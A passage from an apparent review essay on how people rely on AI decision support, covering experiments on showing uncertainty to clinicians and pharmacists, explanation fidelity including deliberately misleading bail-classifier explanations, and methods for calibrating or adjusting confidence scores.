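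It is also unclear whether clinicians should have changed many diagnoses. If the classifier was right on 85 per cent of the images it was certain about, it must have been right on about 71 per cent of the others to reach 81 per cent overall. That is still better than the clinicians' own 66 per cent. They would have scored about 81 per cent, instead of 73 per cent, if they had copied all of its diagnoses. Lower trust ratings for uncertain diagnoses would have been appropriate, but rejecting those diagnoses more often might have made clinicians less accurate.

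A warning can have little effect on doctors who rarely change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a web experiment with dermatologists, participants who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer only 10 per cent of the time.

Doctors may also accept a prediction but guard against it being wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose strep throat from patients' symptoms and photographs. The providers agreed with an AI system more often than with the Centor score, a standard clinical checklist, but reported trusting it less and asked for more confirmatory tests. The experiment did not tell providers how uncertain each prediction was, but it does show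 that a study needs to record follow-up actions as well as diagnoses, because ordering a test is often the best response to a near-even prediction.

Most research on the subject would miss such differences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of health professionals working with AI. Of these, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those 57 did so by asking people.

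### Pharmacists who could see the uncertainty

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, found only two studies in which clinicians saw how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because they followed it too readily. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

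*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures, then accepted or rejected each bottle. They checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI system. The system showed whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and scoring, and recommended acceptance only if all four matched.

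The researchers randomly chose half the pharmacists to see a histogram as well. To produce it, the system ran its neural network 50 times with different connections randomly switched off, and plotted the 50 probabilities for the drug it had identified. A single green bar meant that the runs agreed on a high probability, and a wide spread of colours meant that the system was unsure. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

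| AI's advice | Bottles | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly reject a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Rightly accept the right drug | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Wrongly accept a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Wrongly reject the right drug | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |

Overall, pharmacists made 94.2 per cent of decisions correctly without the histogram and 93.1 per cent with it. Lester and colleagues still prefer the histogram as a safeguard against dispensing the wrong drug, partly because of the third row, where the AI wrongly recommended acceptance. But that row covers only two bottles and 15 pharmacists per group, so the difference between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent is two decisions out of 30.

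The case for the histogram is stronger when all the wrong drugs are counted. For every 100 bottles, pharmacists with the histogram caught about 1.1 more of the 24 wrong drugs and rejected about 2.3 more of the 76 right ones. That is worthwhile if dispensing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary second check, which it surely is. Wrong drugs are much rarer in a real pharmacy, so each extra one caught would mean many more unnecessary checks.

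It is less clear that pharmacists discounted the uncertain advice in particular. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) report that, in the same experiment, every histogram showed high certainty when the AI rightly recommended acceptance. Yet pharmacists with histograms followed this advice less often than those without. When the AI rightly recommended rejection, 16 of the 22 histograms showed uncertainty, and pharmacists with histograms followed that advice more often. Seeing uncertainty on some bottles apparently made them more willing to reject bottles in general. The fourth row is an exception, since pharmacists with histograms were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice to reject the right drug.

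Kim and colleagues also asked pharmacists to rate their trust after each bottle, once they knew whether it had been filled correctly. When the AI rightly recommended rejection, pharmacists with the histogram followed the recommendation more often than those without it, but their trust then fell, while the other group's rose. At the end of the experiment, the histogram group trusted the AI more than the other group did, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

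Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster than those who had the AI without it, which may be partly because they were about seven years younger on average. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the pharmacists' eye movements and found that showing the uncertainty made them look longer at the original images. Both results can be true if they spent less time on other parts of the screen. Checking the images more closely is a sensible response to doubt, even when the final decision stays the same.

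### Clinicians who respond in opposite ways

An average can hide opposite changes, as a study of fetal age shows. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They estimated first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that showed similar parts of earlier images. Clinicians normally take measurements for this task, so estimating by eye was unfamiliar.

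The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, though the second fall was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days. With explanations, some clinicians' errors fell by as much as 7.1 days, while others' rose by up to 4.6. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent. Agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent for another, who reported losing interest in the model's opinion and no longer revealing its predictions.

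Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 26 and the clinician settles on 24, the weight is 4/6, or 0.67. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change. Average trust ratings fell slightly, but not significantly.

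The model gave age ranges of about two weeks without a confidence level for each, so the study can't show whether clinicians discount uncertain estimates. Its results are still a reason for caution about the melanoma study. Equal average trust in certain and uncertain diagnoses could mean that nobody responded to the warning, or that some clinicians trusted the model more and others less. Measuring each clinician's weight of advice at different levels of certainty would distinguish the two.

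### Nurse schedulers who misread a forecast

Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident without helping them see where to be careful. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool with 12 ward managers and four nurses. The tool forecast patients' care needs and staff absences for the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band for the range of likely values. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tested how people read uncertainty, not whether the model's uncertainty was accurate.

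On a seven-point scale, participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. Confidence with a third version, which also showed how accurate earlier forecasts had been, was 4.44, not significantly different from either. Participants were about equally good at finding days that needed a staffing change in all three versions, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

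Many participants could not tell which days were uncertain, so their loss of confidence was not an appropriate response to uncertainty. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the one where the band was highest instead of widest. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, penalising both wrongly chosen and missed days. With the band, participants scored 0.94 on finding days that needed action, but only 0.38 and 0.31 on two questions about uncertainty. A note on how to read the band did not solve the problem.

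The study measured how well participants read the forecasts and how confident they felt, but not whether they gave uncertain forecasts less weight. It counted how many of the tool's scheduling suggestions they accepted, but only to test the effect of explanations. They accepted about 4.4 of six suggestions without explanations and 4.5 with them. One participant asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty. Another proposed scheduling spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain.

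## Unfaithful explanations and uncertain inputs: whether people notice

Even when there is no reason to doubt a prediction, its explanation may misrepresent what the classifier did or rest on uncertain measurements. People report less trust in some systems whose explanations look like nonsense, but they have no reliable way to recognise a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. In one study, most law students who saw a sensible-looking explanation of a bail classifier were willing to deploy the classifier, although it used race and gender.

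### Random words as reasons

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, separately varied a classifier's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations. Participants acted as a social media administrator for a company that targets teenagers and young adults. They first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive on their own, then sorted 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's help. Both sets contained the same tweets, so the researchers could see which answers changed. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable responses, about 32 in each of nine groups.

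The three classifiers were right on 97, 76 and 3 per cent of test tweets. The researchers made the worst one by training the best one's design on reversed labels. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words in each tweet. These were the words that most influenced the classifier in the high-fidelity version, and randomly chosen words in the low-fidelity version.

The researchers checked the difference by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. With the high-fidelity words, the classifier gave the same answer as it did for the whole tweet 97 to 100 per cent of the time. With random words, it did so 72 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

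The table shows average trust on a 19-item questionnaire and how often participants switched to the classifier's answer when they had first disagreed with it:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Switched when it was wrong | Switched when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |
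| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% | 27% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% | 33% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% | 17% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% | 25% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% | 33% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. Highlighting random words significantly lowered trust in the 76 per cent classifier, while highlighting faithful words left it unchanged. For the 97 per cent classifier, both kinds of explanation lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect human-like reasons and that even faithful highlights disappoint them because these reflect statistical patterns.

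Highlighting random words did not make the 76 per cent classifier less accurate, so its predictions deserved as much trust as before. But participants could not tell from the screen whether the nonsensical highlights were a bad explanation of a good classifier or a good explanation of a bad one. They were probably reacting to how the explanation looked. The paper leaves open whether people would also accept an unfaithful explanation that looked meaningful.

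The fidelity check may also explain why random words did most harm to the middle classifier. On the tweets that participants saw, random words reproduced that classifier's answers only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the other two.

### Reported trust and actual switching

Participants who used the 97 per cent classifier without an explanation reported the most trust, but they rarely accepted its wrong predictions. Those who saw words that faithfully explained its predictions reported less trust, yet accepted its wrong predictions six times as often. Papenmeier (2019) calls this evidence conflicting in *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis on which the paper is based.

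The behavioural evidence is limited because each person had only one chance to follow a mistake by the best classifier, so the gap between 36 and 6 per cent is roughly 11 people against two. Papenmeier and colleagues say that the measure needs validating. A higher score is a bad sign, because following a wrong prediction on a tweet one has already sorted correctly is overreliance.

The paper's explanation for the gap draws on a 1978 experiment in which people often agreed to a small request when given any reason, even an empty one. Participants may have followed the classifier without much thought but answered the questionnaire attentively. If so, random words should have persuaded them about as well as faithful ones. The random words seem to have persuaded fewer people (17 per cent against 36), but the difference is only about six people.

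The 76 per cent classifier made three or four mistakes in each set of tweets, so its figures for wrong predictions are more informative. Participants followed the wrong predictions about equally often whatever they saw. With random words, they took the classifier's good advice less often than with no explanation (19 per cent against 33). They also more often abandoned a wrong answer they had at first shared with the classifier (19 per cent against 5). The random words therefore seem to have made people less willing to go along with the classifier in general.

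Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. Their bad classifier was only 3 per cent accurate, which made the test easy, since participants could see that it was wrong about nearly every tweet.

### Altered charts of student performance

People can't check predictions so easily in most tasks where they might want a classifier. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used predictions of school students' grades, from A+ to F, based on ten attributes such as absences and study time. Their 30 participants, recruited through the researchers' social networks, saw one student's predicted grade with a LIME chart, a SHAP chart or no explanation, then predicted a new student's grade.

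The researchers edited the charts by hand. High-fidelity charts matched a ranking of the features by importance to the model, and low-fidelity charts differed substantially from it. Participants reported about the same trust in all conditions. On the "behaviour-based" measure, scores were significantly higher with either kind of chart than with no explanation, and did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

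This seems to contradict the tweet experiment, where random words lowered reported trust in two of the three classifiers and neither kind of explanation raised it in any. But the two studies' behavioural measures have little in common: the tweet study defined trust as following the classifier into a mistake, while the student study used the share of a participant's decisions that were appropriate, which is closer to accuracy. A participant who learned something useful from a chart would score higher on the student study's measure without trusting the model more.

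Participants in the student study also had the true ranking of features. They could use it to correct a misleading chart, which may be why low-fidelity charts did no detectable harm. The charts probably also looked credible, because few people know how much absences should count compared with study time, but it's obvious that a random word doesn't make a tweet offensive. The study had 30 participants who did each kind of task only twice, so it could also have missed a real difference between high and low fidelity.

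The definition of fidelity also has a problem. The true ranking came from permutation importance, a global measure of how much a model's accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled across all cases. A feature can matter little overall and still decide one student's predicted grade, so editing a local explanation to match the global ranking may make it less faithful to that student's prediction.

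Another part of the study tested unstable explanations. After two small changes to a student's record, the LIME chart changed either slightly or a great deal. Participants made significantly fewer appropriate decisions with the unstable charts, but their reported trust did not differ detectably. Unstable explanations may therefore worsen people's decisions without lowering their trust.

### How much error people can tolerate

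In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented both the data and the AI, which let them control fidelity exactly rather than vary it crudely with random words or hand-edited charts. Their 200 participants saw line graphs with a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed what the AI had used to choose between two classes. The highlight overlapped with the stretch the AI had actually used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, with no knowledge of the subject to fall back on.

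Participants' predictions were less accurate at 70 per cent overlap than at 100, but accuracy did not fall further at 55. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Lower overlap mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the AI's rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than guessing.

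Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI correlated with how accurately they predicted it only when the highlights were fully correct. A feeling of understanding is therefore least informative when the explanation is unfaithful, and users normally can't tell when it is. The experiment measured understanding, not reliance, so it doesn't show whether participants would have followed the AI's wrong predictions.

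Baer and colleagues review earlier experiments that found that clearly incorrect explanations made people's decisions worse. Those experiments used tasks about bird species, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which people could in principle spot the errors themselves.

### From an uncertain reading to an uncertain reason

An explanation can match the classifier perfectly and still be doubtful because the inputs are uncertain. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied this in *Show or Suppress?* with a system that predicts a wine's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, using five chemical properties. The readings for two of them, alcohol and "vinegar taint" (volatile acidity), had measurement errors.

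In a linear local model, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If the value is uncertain, so is the contribution:

contribution = w × (x ± ε)

Here w is the weight, x the reading and ε the measurement error. The system draws many plausible readings from the distribution of errors, calculates the contribution for each and reports the spread. If the weight is fixed, the standard deviation of the contribution is the absolute value of the weight times the standard deviation of the reading.

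Suppose each percentage point of alcohol adds 2 points to the score, and a wine's measured alcohol is one percentage point below average. Alcohol then contributes −2 points. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the contribution has a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose the contribution of vinegar taint has a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of 1.25 points (the square root of 1² + 0.75²), which is less than the sum of the two standard deviations, 1.75.

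If an inspector accepts wines that score above 50 and the model predicts 51, these errors leave about a 79 per cent chance that exact readings would also give a score above 50. Uncertainty in the reasons therefore makes the prediction uncertain too. The calculation leaves out the model's own mistakes, which would bring the chance closer to 50 per cent.

### Displaying the uncertainty or shifting the weight

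The "Show" design displays a range next to each contribution, such as −2.0 ± 1.6, chosen to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The "Suppress" design changes the explanation so that it depends less on poorly measured features. It does so by adding a penalty to the loss that LIME minimises:

λ × sum over features of (σ × w)²

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the feature's reading and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A perfectly measured feature has no penalty. The fit shrinks the weights of imperfectly measured features and increases weights elsewhere to keep the total close to the model's prediction. In one of the paper's examples, alcohol's contribution falls from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's shrinks from −1.2 to −0.5, while sulphur dioxide's rises from 0.9 to 1.4. The five contributions add up to 2.3 before these changes and 2.6 after.

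In simulations, suppressed explanations were often less sensitive to noisy readings, especially where ordinary LIME fitted poorly. But suppression does not change the model that makes the prediction, which still depends on the alcohol reading as much as before. The suppressed explanation therefore understates both alcohol's role and the uncertainty of the score. The researchers discuss this mismatch and describe a way to retrain the model itself with a similar penalty, but participants did not use that version.

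The main experiment's analysis included 131 crowd workers. Each judged 15 wines with one of five designs and 15 with another. The designs were no explanation, an ordinary chart, Show, Suppress, and a combination that displayed the uncertainty remaining after suppression. Everyone could see the uncertainty of the readings and of the final score.

With the ordinary chart, participants made 12.6 correct decisions out of 15. With Show, participants made 12.0, which was not a significant difference, and took 3 seconds longer per wine. Show did not detectably change trust or confidence. With Suppress, participants made 13.9 correct decisions and reported more trust and confidence. Their average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale where 1 meant "slightly agree" that they trusted the system and 2 meant "agree".

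All the wines had predicted scores between 40 and 60, on average about 2 points from the threshold of 50. The researchers told participants that these were borderline cases and that the system might be wrong. This makes the experiment one of the closest to a test of near-even predictions. However, the researchers chose only wines that the system had placed on the correct side of the threshold, so anyone who always followed the system would have been right every time.

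That choice makes Suppress look better than it should. The system's typical error was about 4 points, twice the average distance from the threshold. If its errors were normally distributed, unselected predictions this close to 50 would be right only about 63 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, if Suppress increased agreement with right and wrong predictions equally, the gain of 1.3 correct decisions would shrink to about a third of a decision, and people would follow more of the system's mistakes. Wang, Zhang and Lim themselves expect suppressed explanations to encourage inappropriate trust when predictions are wrong.

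Interviews with 12 people from a university help to explain why showing the uncertainty had so little average effect. One interviewee became less certain of the score after seeing the ranges on its components, although these only broke down an uncertainty already on the screen. Some planned for the worst case and lowered their estimates, while another assumed the best case and raised his. Another interviewee thought a low vinegar reading should count in a wine's favour, but the system gave it −0.1. When she saw that the range was ±1.0, she added a point to the score to bring it into line with her own view.

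The experiment found a similar division. With Show, people who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the system's by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for people less tolerant of uncertainty. The same ranges may lead one person but not another to discount a prediction, for reasons unrelated to how likely it is to be right.

### An explanation that leaves out race

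Explanations can also be designed to mislead. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 law students which features a classifier should and should not use to predict whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students considered race and gender the most unacceptable features, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court the most desirable. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the desirable features.

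Forty-one of the students saw either the classifier itself (a readable set of if-then rules) or one of three simpler rule sets that imitated it. Each student said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Match with the classifier's answers | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the desirable features | 98.9% | 10% |
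| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the desirable features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but a difference between one student in ten and seven or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

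The misleading rules could match the classifier so closely because features carry overlapping information. Suppose a classifier answers "risky" whenever a forbidden feature is above zero, and an innocent-looking feature always has the same value as the forbidden one. A rule that applies the same test to the innocent-looking feature will always give the classifier's answer. Its fidelity, measured by how often the answers match, is perfect even though it gives the wrong reason. In real data the overlap is less exact, but several permitted features together can serve as a proxy for race.

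The students therefore had no reason to expect a problem unless somebody showed them the missing features. In a small follow-up, six more students could ask for explanations from different angles, such as how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. These explanations were global and the question was about the whole classifier, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a misleading explanation of one near-even prediction.

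*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations of a model that assesses candidates. Some participants also saw accuracy statistics, and others saw these together with histograms and profiles of similar candidates. As the title indicates, this additional information can lead people to support a discriminatory model without good reason.

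### Fidelity scores and ranges on the reasons

Rating each explanation with a number would have backfired for the bail classifier, because a fidelity score of 98 per cent would have made the most misleading explanation look trustworthy. A score for how well a local model matches the classifier at the case itself would at least show users the mismatches that LIME can produce.

Recent experiments come close to testing such a score. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the influential parts of the image and a "reliability score" for how closely the image resembled the training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11.

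This reliability score rates the prediction, not the explanation. Everyone saw it, so the study can't show what difference it made. The researchers varied what people learned beforehand, but only one piece of information reliably affected how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. This was a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation. The match did not steadily improve with practice over the 15 cases.

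Ranges on feature contributions are also becoming easier to compute. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates them for SHAP and compares confident predictions with ambiguous ones, but its experiments test the method, not how people use it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested intervals on people, in explanations of how the inputs would have to change to alter the prediction. These explanations increased reliance compared with no explanation, except when the researchers hid key features. However, the intervals did not measure uncertainty about the explanation.

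It is also unclear whether people would correctly read uncertainty ranges shown on the reasons for a prediction. *FINCH* (2025) reports a small test of a tool that displays uncertainty in local explanations, in which one experienced machine-learning user at first mistook this for uncertainty in the prediction. That confusion would lead people to discount a good prediction because its explanation was poor. Ward staff in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues made a different mistake when they misread forecast bands, although earlier research had found that people could read such bands without instruction.

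The opposite risk is that a tidy explanation makes an uncertain prediction look certain. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns of this and notes that LIME uses the model's single best estimate and ignores how uncertain the model is about it.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by showing people the classifier's confidence alongside a label that puts the local model's probability close to 50 per cent. A good test would keep the case and the classifier's prediction the same, and randomly vary whether the label shows 55 or 95 per cent for the local model. If the classifier is well calibrated and 95 per cent confident, people who understood the label would trust the reasons less when it showed 55 per cent, but follow the prediction just as often.

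Such a test would need about 380 disagreements per version to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in switching from 60 to 50 per cent. If each person judges 20 cases and disagrees with the classifier on 30 per cent of them, that requires more than 64 people per version, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

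## City photographs: confidence scores that are too high or too low

A confidence score of 55 per cent is a reason to trust a prediction less only if the score is accurate. If such predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, people who take the score seriously will reject good advice. In two online experiments with 126 people each, researchers made a model's stated confidence too low or too high without changing its accuracy. Few participants in the first experiment noticed. In the second, a warning made most people notice, but their decisions were no better.

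Participants had to tell whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The model was always right on 70 per cent of the photographs, while people alone were right on about 65 per cent. Its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group, and individual scores were up to 15 points higher or lower. The table shows the results of the first experiment:

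| Average confidence | Advice adopted in disagreements | Gain in accuracy | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Someone who always copied the model would have gained only about 5 points of accuracy. The group with accurate scores gained more than twice that, so they must have been fairly good at choosing which advice to follow. Scores that were too low reduced accuracy by about 5 points, or one or two of the 30 photographs, because people kept too many of their own wrong answers. Scores that were too high reduced it by almost as much, because people followed more of the model's mistakes.

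The last column comes from a question participants answered after ten practice photographs without feedback. They chose between "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident", so guessing would have been right a third of the time. People evidently could not detect a 10-point error from the photographs alone.

The "accurate" scores matched the model's accuracy only on average. The researchers did not ensure that predictions scored at 60 per cent were right 60 per cent of the time, so the experiment can't show how well people use scores that are accurate at every level.

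### A false coin flip

The harm from a confidence score that is wrongly close to even is easiest to calculate with two classes. Suppose that a person is right 65 per cent of the time, that a model's predictions with a confidence score of 55 per cent are right 75 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. A person who believes the score will reasonably keep their own answer when the two disagree, expecting to be right 60 per cent of the time, but they will be right only 38 per cent of the time.

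In a more extreme example, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI suggested an answer to each puzzle and described its confidence as high, medium or low. Its suggestions were right half the time. People's accuracy rose by 20 points when the AI's confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but by only 2 points when this was reversed.

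People whose first answer was wrong mostly rejected a correct prediction shown with low confidence and mostly accepted one shown with high confidence. The paper's odds ratio, which is above 1 when rejection is more common, was 5.96 for low confidence and 0.53 for high confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of case "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. Even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes right when its confidence is low. If it were always wrong in those cases, its low scores would still be too high. The study therefore shows how strongly people respond to a label, but the 18-point difference doesn't estimate what recalibrating a real model would achieve.

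### Warning people about the error

In the second city-photograph experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants whether the model was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each of the ten practice photographs whether they had been right, and then saw the model's overall accuracy. About 75 per cent of those with a miscalibrated model now recognised the miscalibration.

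People adopted the overconfident model's advice in 46 per cent of disagreements, down from 70 per cent in the first experiment. They followed fewer of its mistakes but also accepted less of its good advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point rise in the first experiment.

People with the underconfident model should have followed it more once they knew that it was right more often than its scores suggested. They adopted its advice in 45 per cent of disagreements, compared with 40 per cent before, and gained 7.0 points instead of 6.5, but neither change was significant. People gained 12.5 points when the scores were accurate.

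People who learned that the scores were wrong also reported less trust in the predictions, although the model's accuracy had not changed. The researchers suggest that people judge a computer much as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The warning's wording may also have contributed. It described an overconfident model as one that might report 90 per cent confidence and be right 70 per cent of the time, which is twice the real gap. Someone who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80 per cent would get 60 per cent, which is below people's own accuracy. But this can't explain the other group, because the warning about underconfidence exaggerated the gap equally and should have made people follow the model too much.

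### How developers correct the scores

Since warnings did not help, it seems better to correct the scores before anyone sees them. Developers do this with cases that they did not use to train the model and whose outcomes they know. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe several methods. The table applies three of them to an invented overconfident model with two classes and 100 cases at each level of confidence:

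| Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52 | 52% | 52% | 53% |
| 65% | 60 | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| 75% | 58 | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| 85% | 70 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 80 | 80% | 80% | 81% |

Binning sorts the predictions into bands by score and replaces each score with the share of predictions in its band that were right. With only 100 cases in a band, that share can easily be off by 10 percentage points, so the new scores partly reflect chance. Here, predictions originally scored at 75 per cent get a lower new score than those originally scored at 65 per cent.

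Isotonic regression ensures that a higher original score never leads to a lower corrected one. It merges the two bands that are out of order and assigns both bands their average, 59 per cent. It can follow any pattern that keeps this order, so with few cases it can fit chance variation.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number t, and a value of about 2 fits these cases well. A score of 95 per cent has log-odds of 2.94, and halving that gives 1.47, which converts to 81 per cent. Because the method estimates only t, it needs few cases, but it can correct only one kind of error. Platt scaling, an older, related method, multiplies the model's output by one number and adds another.

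Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. In the example, it is 11 points before correction and 2 points after temperature scaling. It is zero after binning, but only because binning set each band's confidence to the accuracy measured on these same cases, so developers need to measure the error on new ones.

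Temperature scaling can't correct a mistaken score of 50 per cent, because it divides the log-odds by the temperature, t, and the log-odds at 50 per cent are zero. Scores just above 50 per cent hardly move unless t is extreme. Raising 55 per cent to 75 per cent would require a t of 0.18, which would also raise 65 per cent to 97 per cent. Binning and isotonic regression can correct near-even scores separately from higher ones.

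Even good recalibration does not make scores reliable in the cases that matter most to the person, which are those where the person and the AI disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026) studied teams of people and AI systems in a question-answering game. When the two disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance as a guide. A model can be right on 70 per cent of all cases but on a much smaller share of those where a competent person disagrees with it, so developers should also check calibration on disagreements.

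### Adjusting scores for human perception

People may also misread an accurate score. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people make risky choices. According to the theory, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. One standard formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it has in people's decisions, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, from a survey of Americans. With that value, a stated 90 per cent counts as about 79 per cent, and a stated 50 per cent counts as about 46 per cent.

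They calibrated a model with isotonic regression and then approximately reversed this formula, so that the number people perceived would match the calibrated one. A 20 per cent probability became 13 per cent on the screen, 50 per cent became 56, and 80 per cent became 94. (The exact reverse of 80 per cent would be about 91.)

In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay it. Calibration alone reduced the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 8.9 points to 0.8, but it hardly changed the correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings. Adding the adjustment for prospect theory made the correlation significantly higher than with calibration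 alone in both experiments. People's reported trust did not differ significantly between the real models' scores, whether or not the scores were adjusted.

A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better decisions. The loan experiment paid bonuses for good decisions, but the paper reports only the average bonus across all participants, not whether people earned more with adjusted scores. The adjustment also spreads the scores out, which can raise the correlation by itself. If people's ratings vary somewhat at random, scores from 13 to 94 per cent will correlate with them better than scores from 20 to 80 per cent.

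To rule out an effect of the numbers alone, the researchers showed another group similar adjusted scores with random outcomes, and the correlation was lower. But these participants saw the outcome after every scenario and could have learned that the scores were useless, so the lower correlation does not rule out that effect.

The adjustment is a particular problem for near-even predictions. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the screen could show a 56 per cent chance of rain or a 56 per cent chance of dry weather, and the forecast would seem to favour whichever outcome was shown.

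### When exaggeration helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes adjusting confidence scores to make people's final answers as accurate as possible. Participants chose between two answers when identifying cities, art periods, sarcasm and income levels. The average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated, served as the advice in place of an AI's.

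People changed their response after seeing advice only about half the time. The researchers trained neural networks to predict when they would change it and by how much, then searched for the adjustment that should produce the best final answers. It had the form

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

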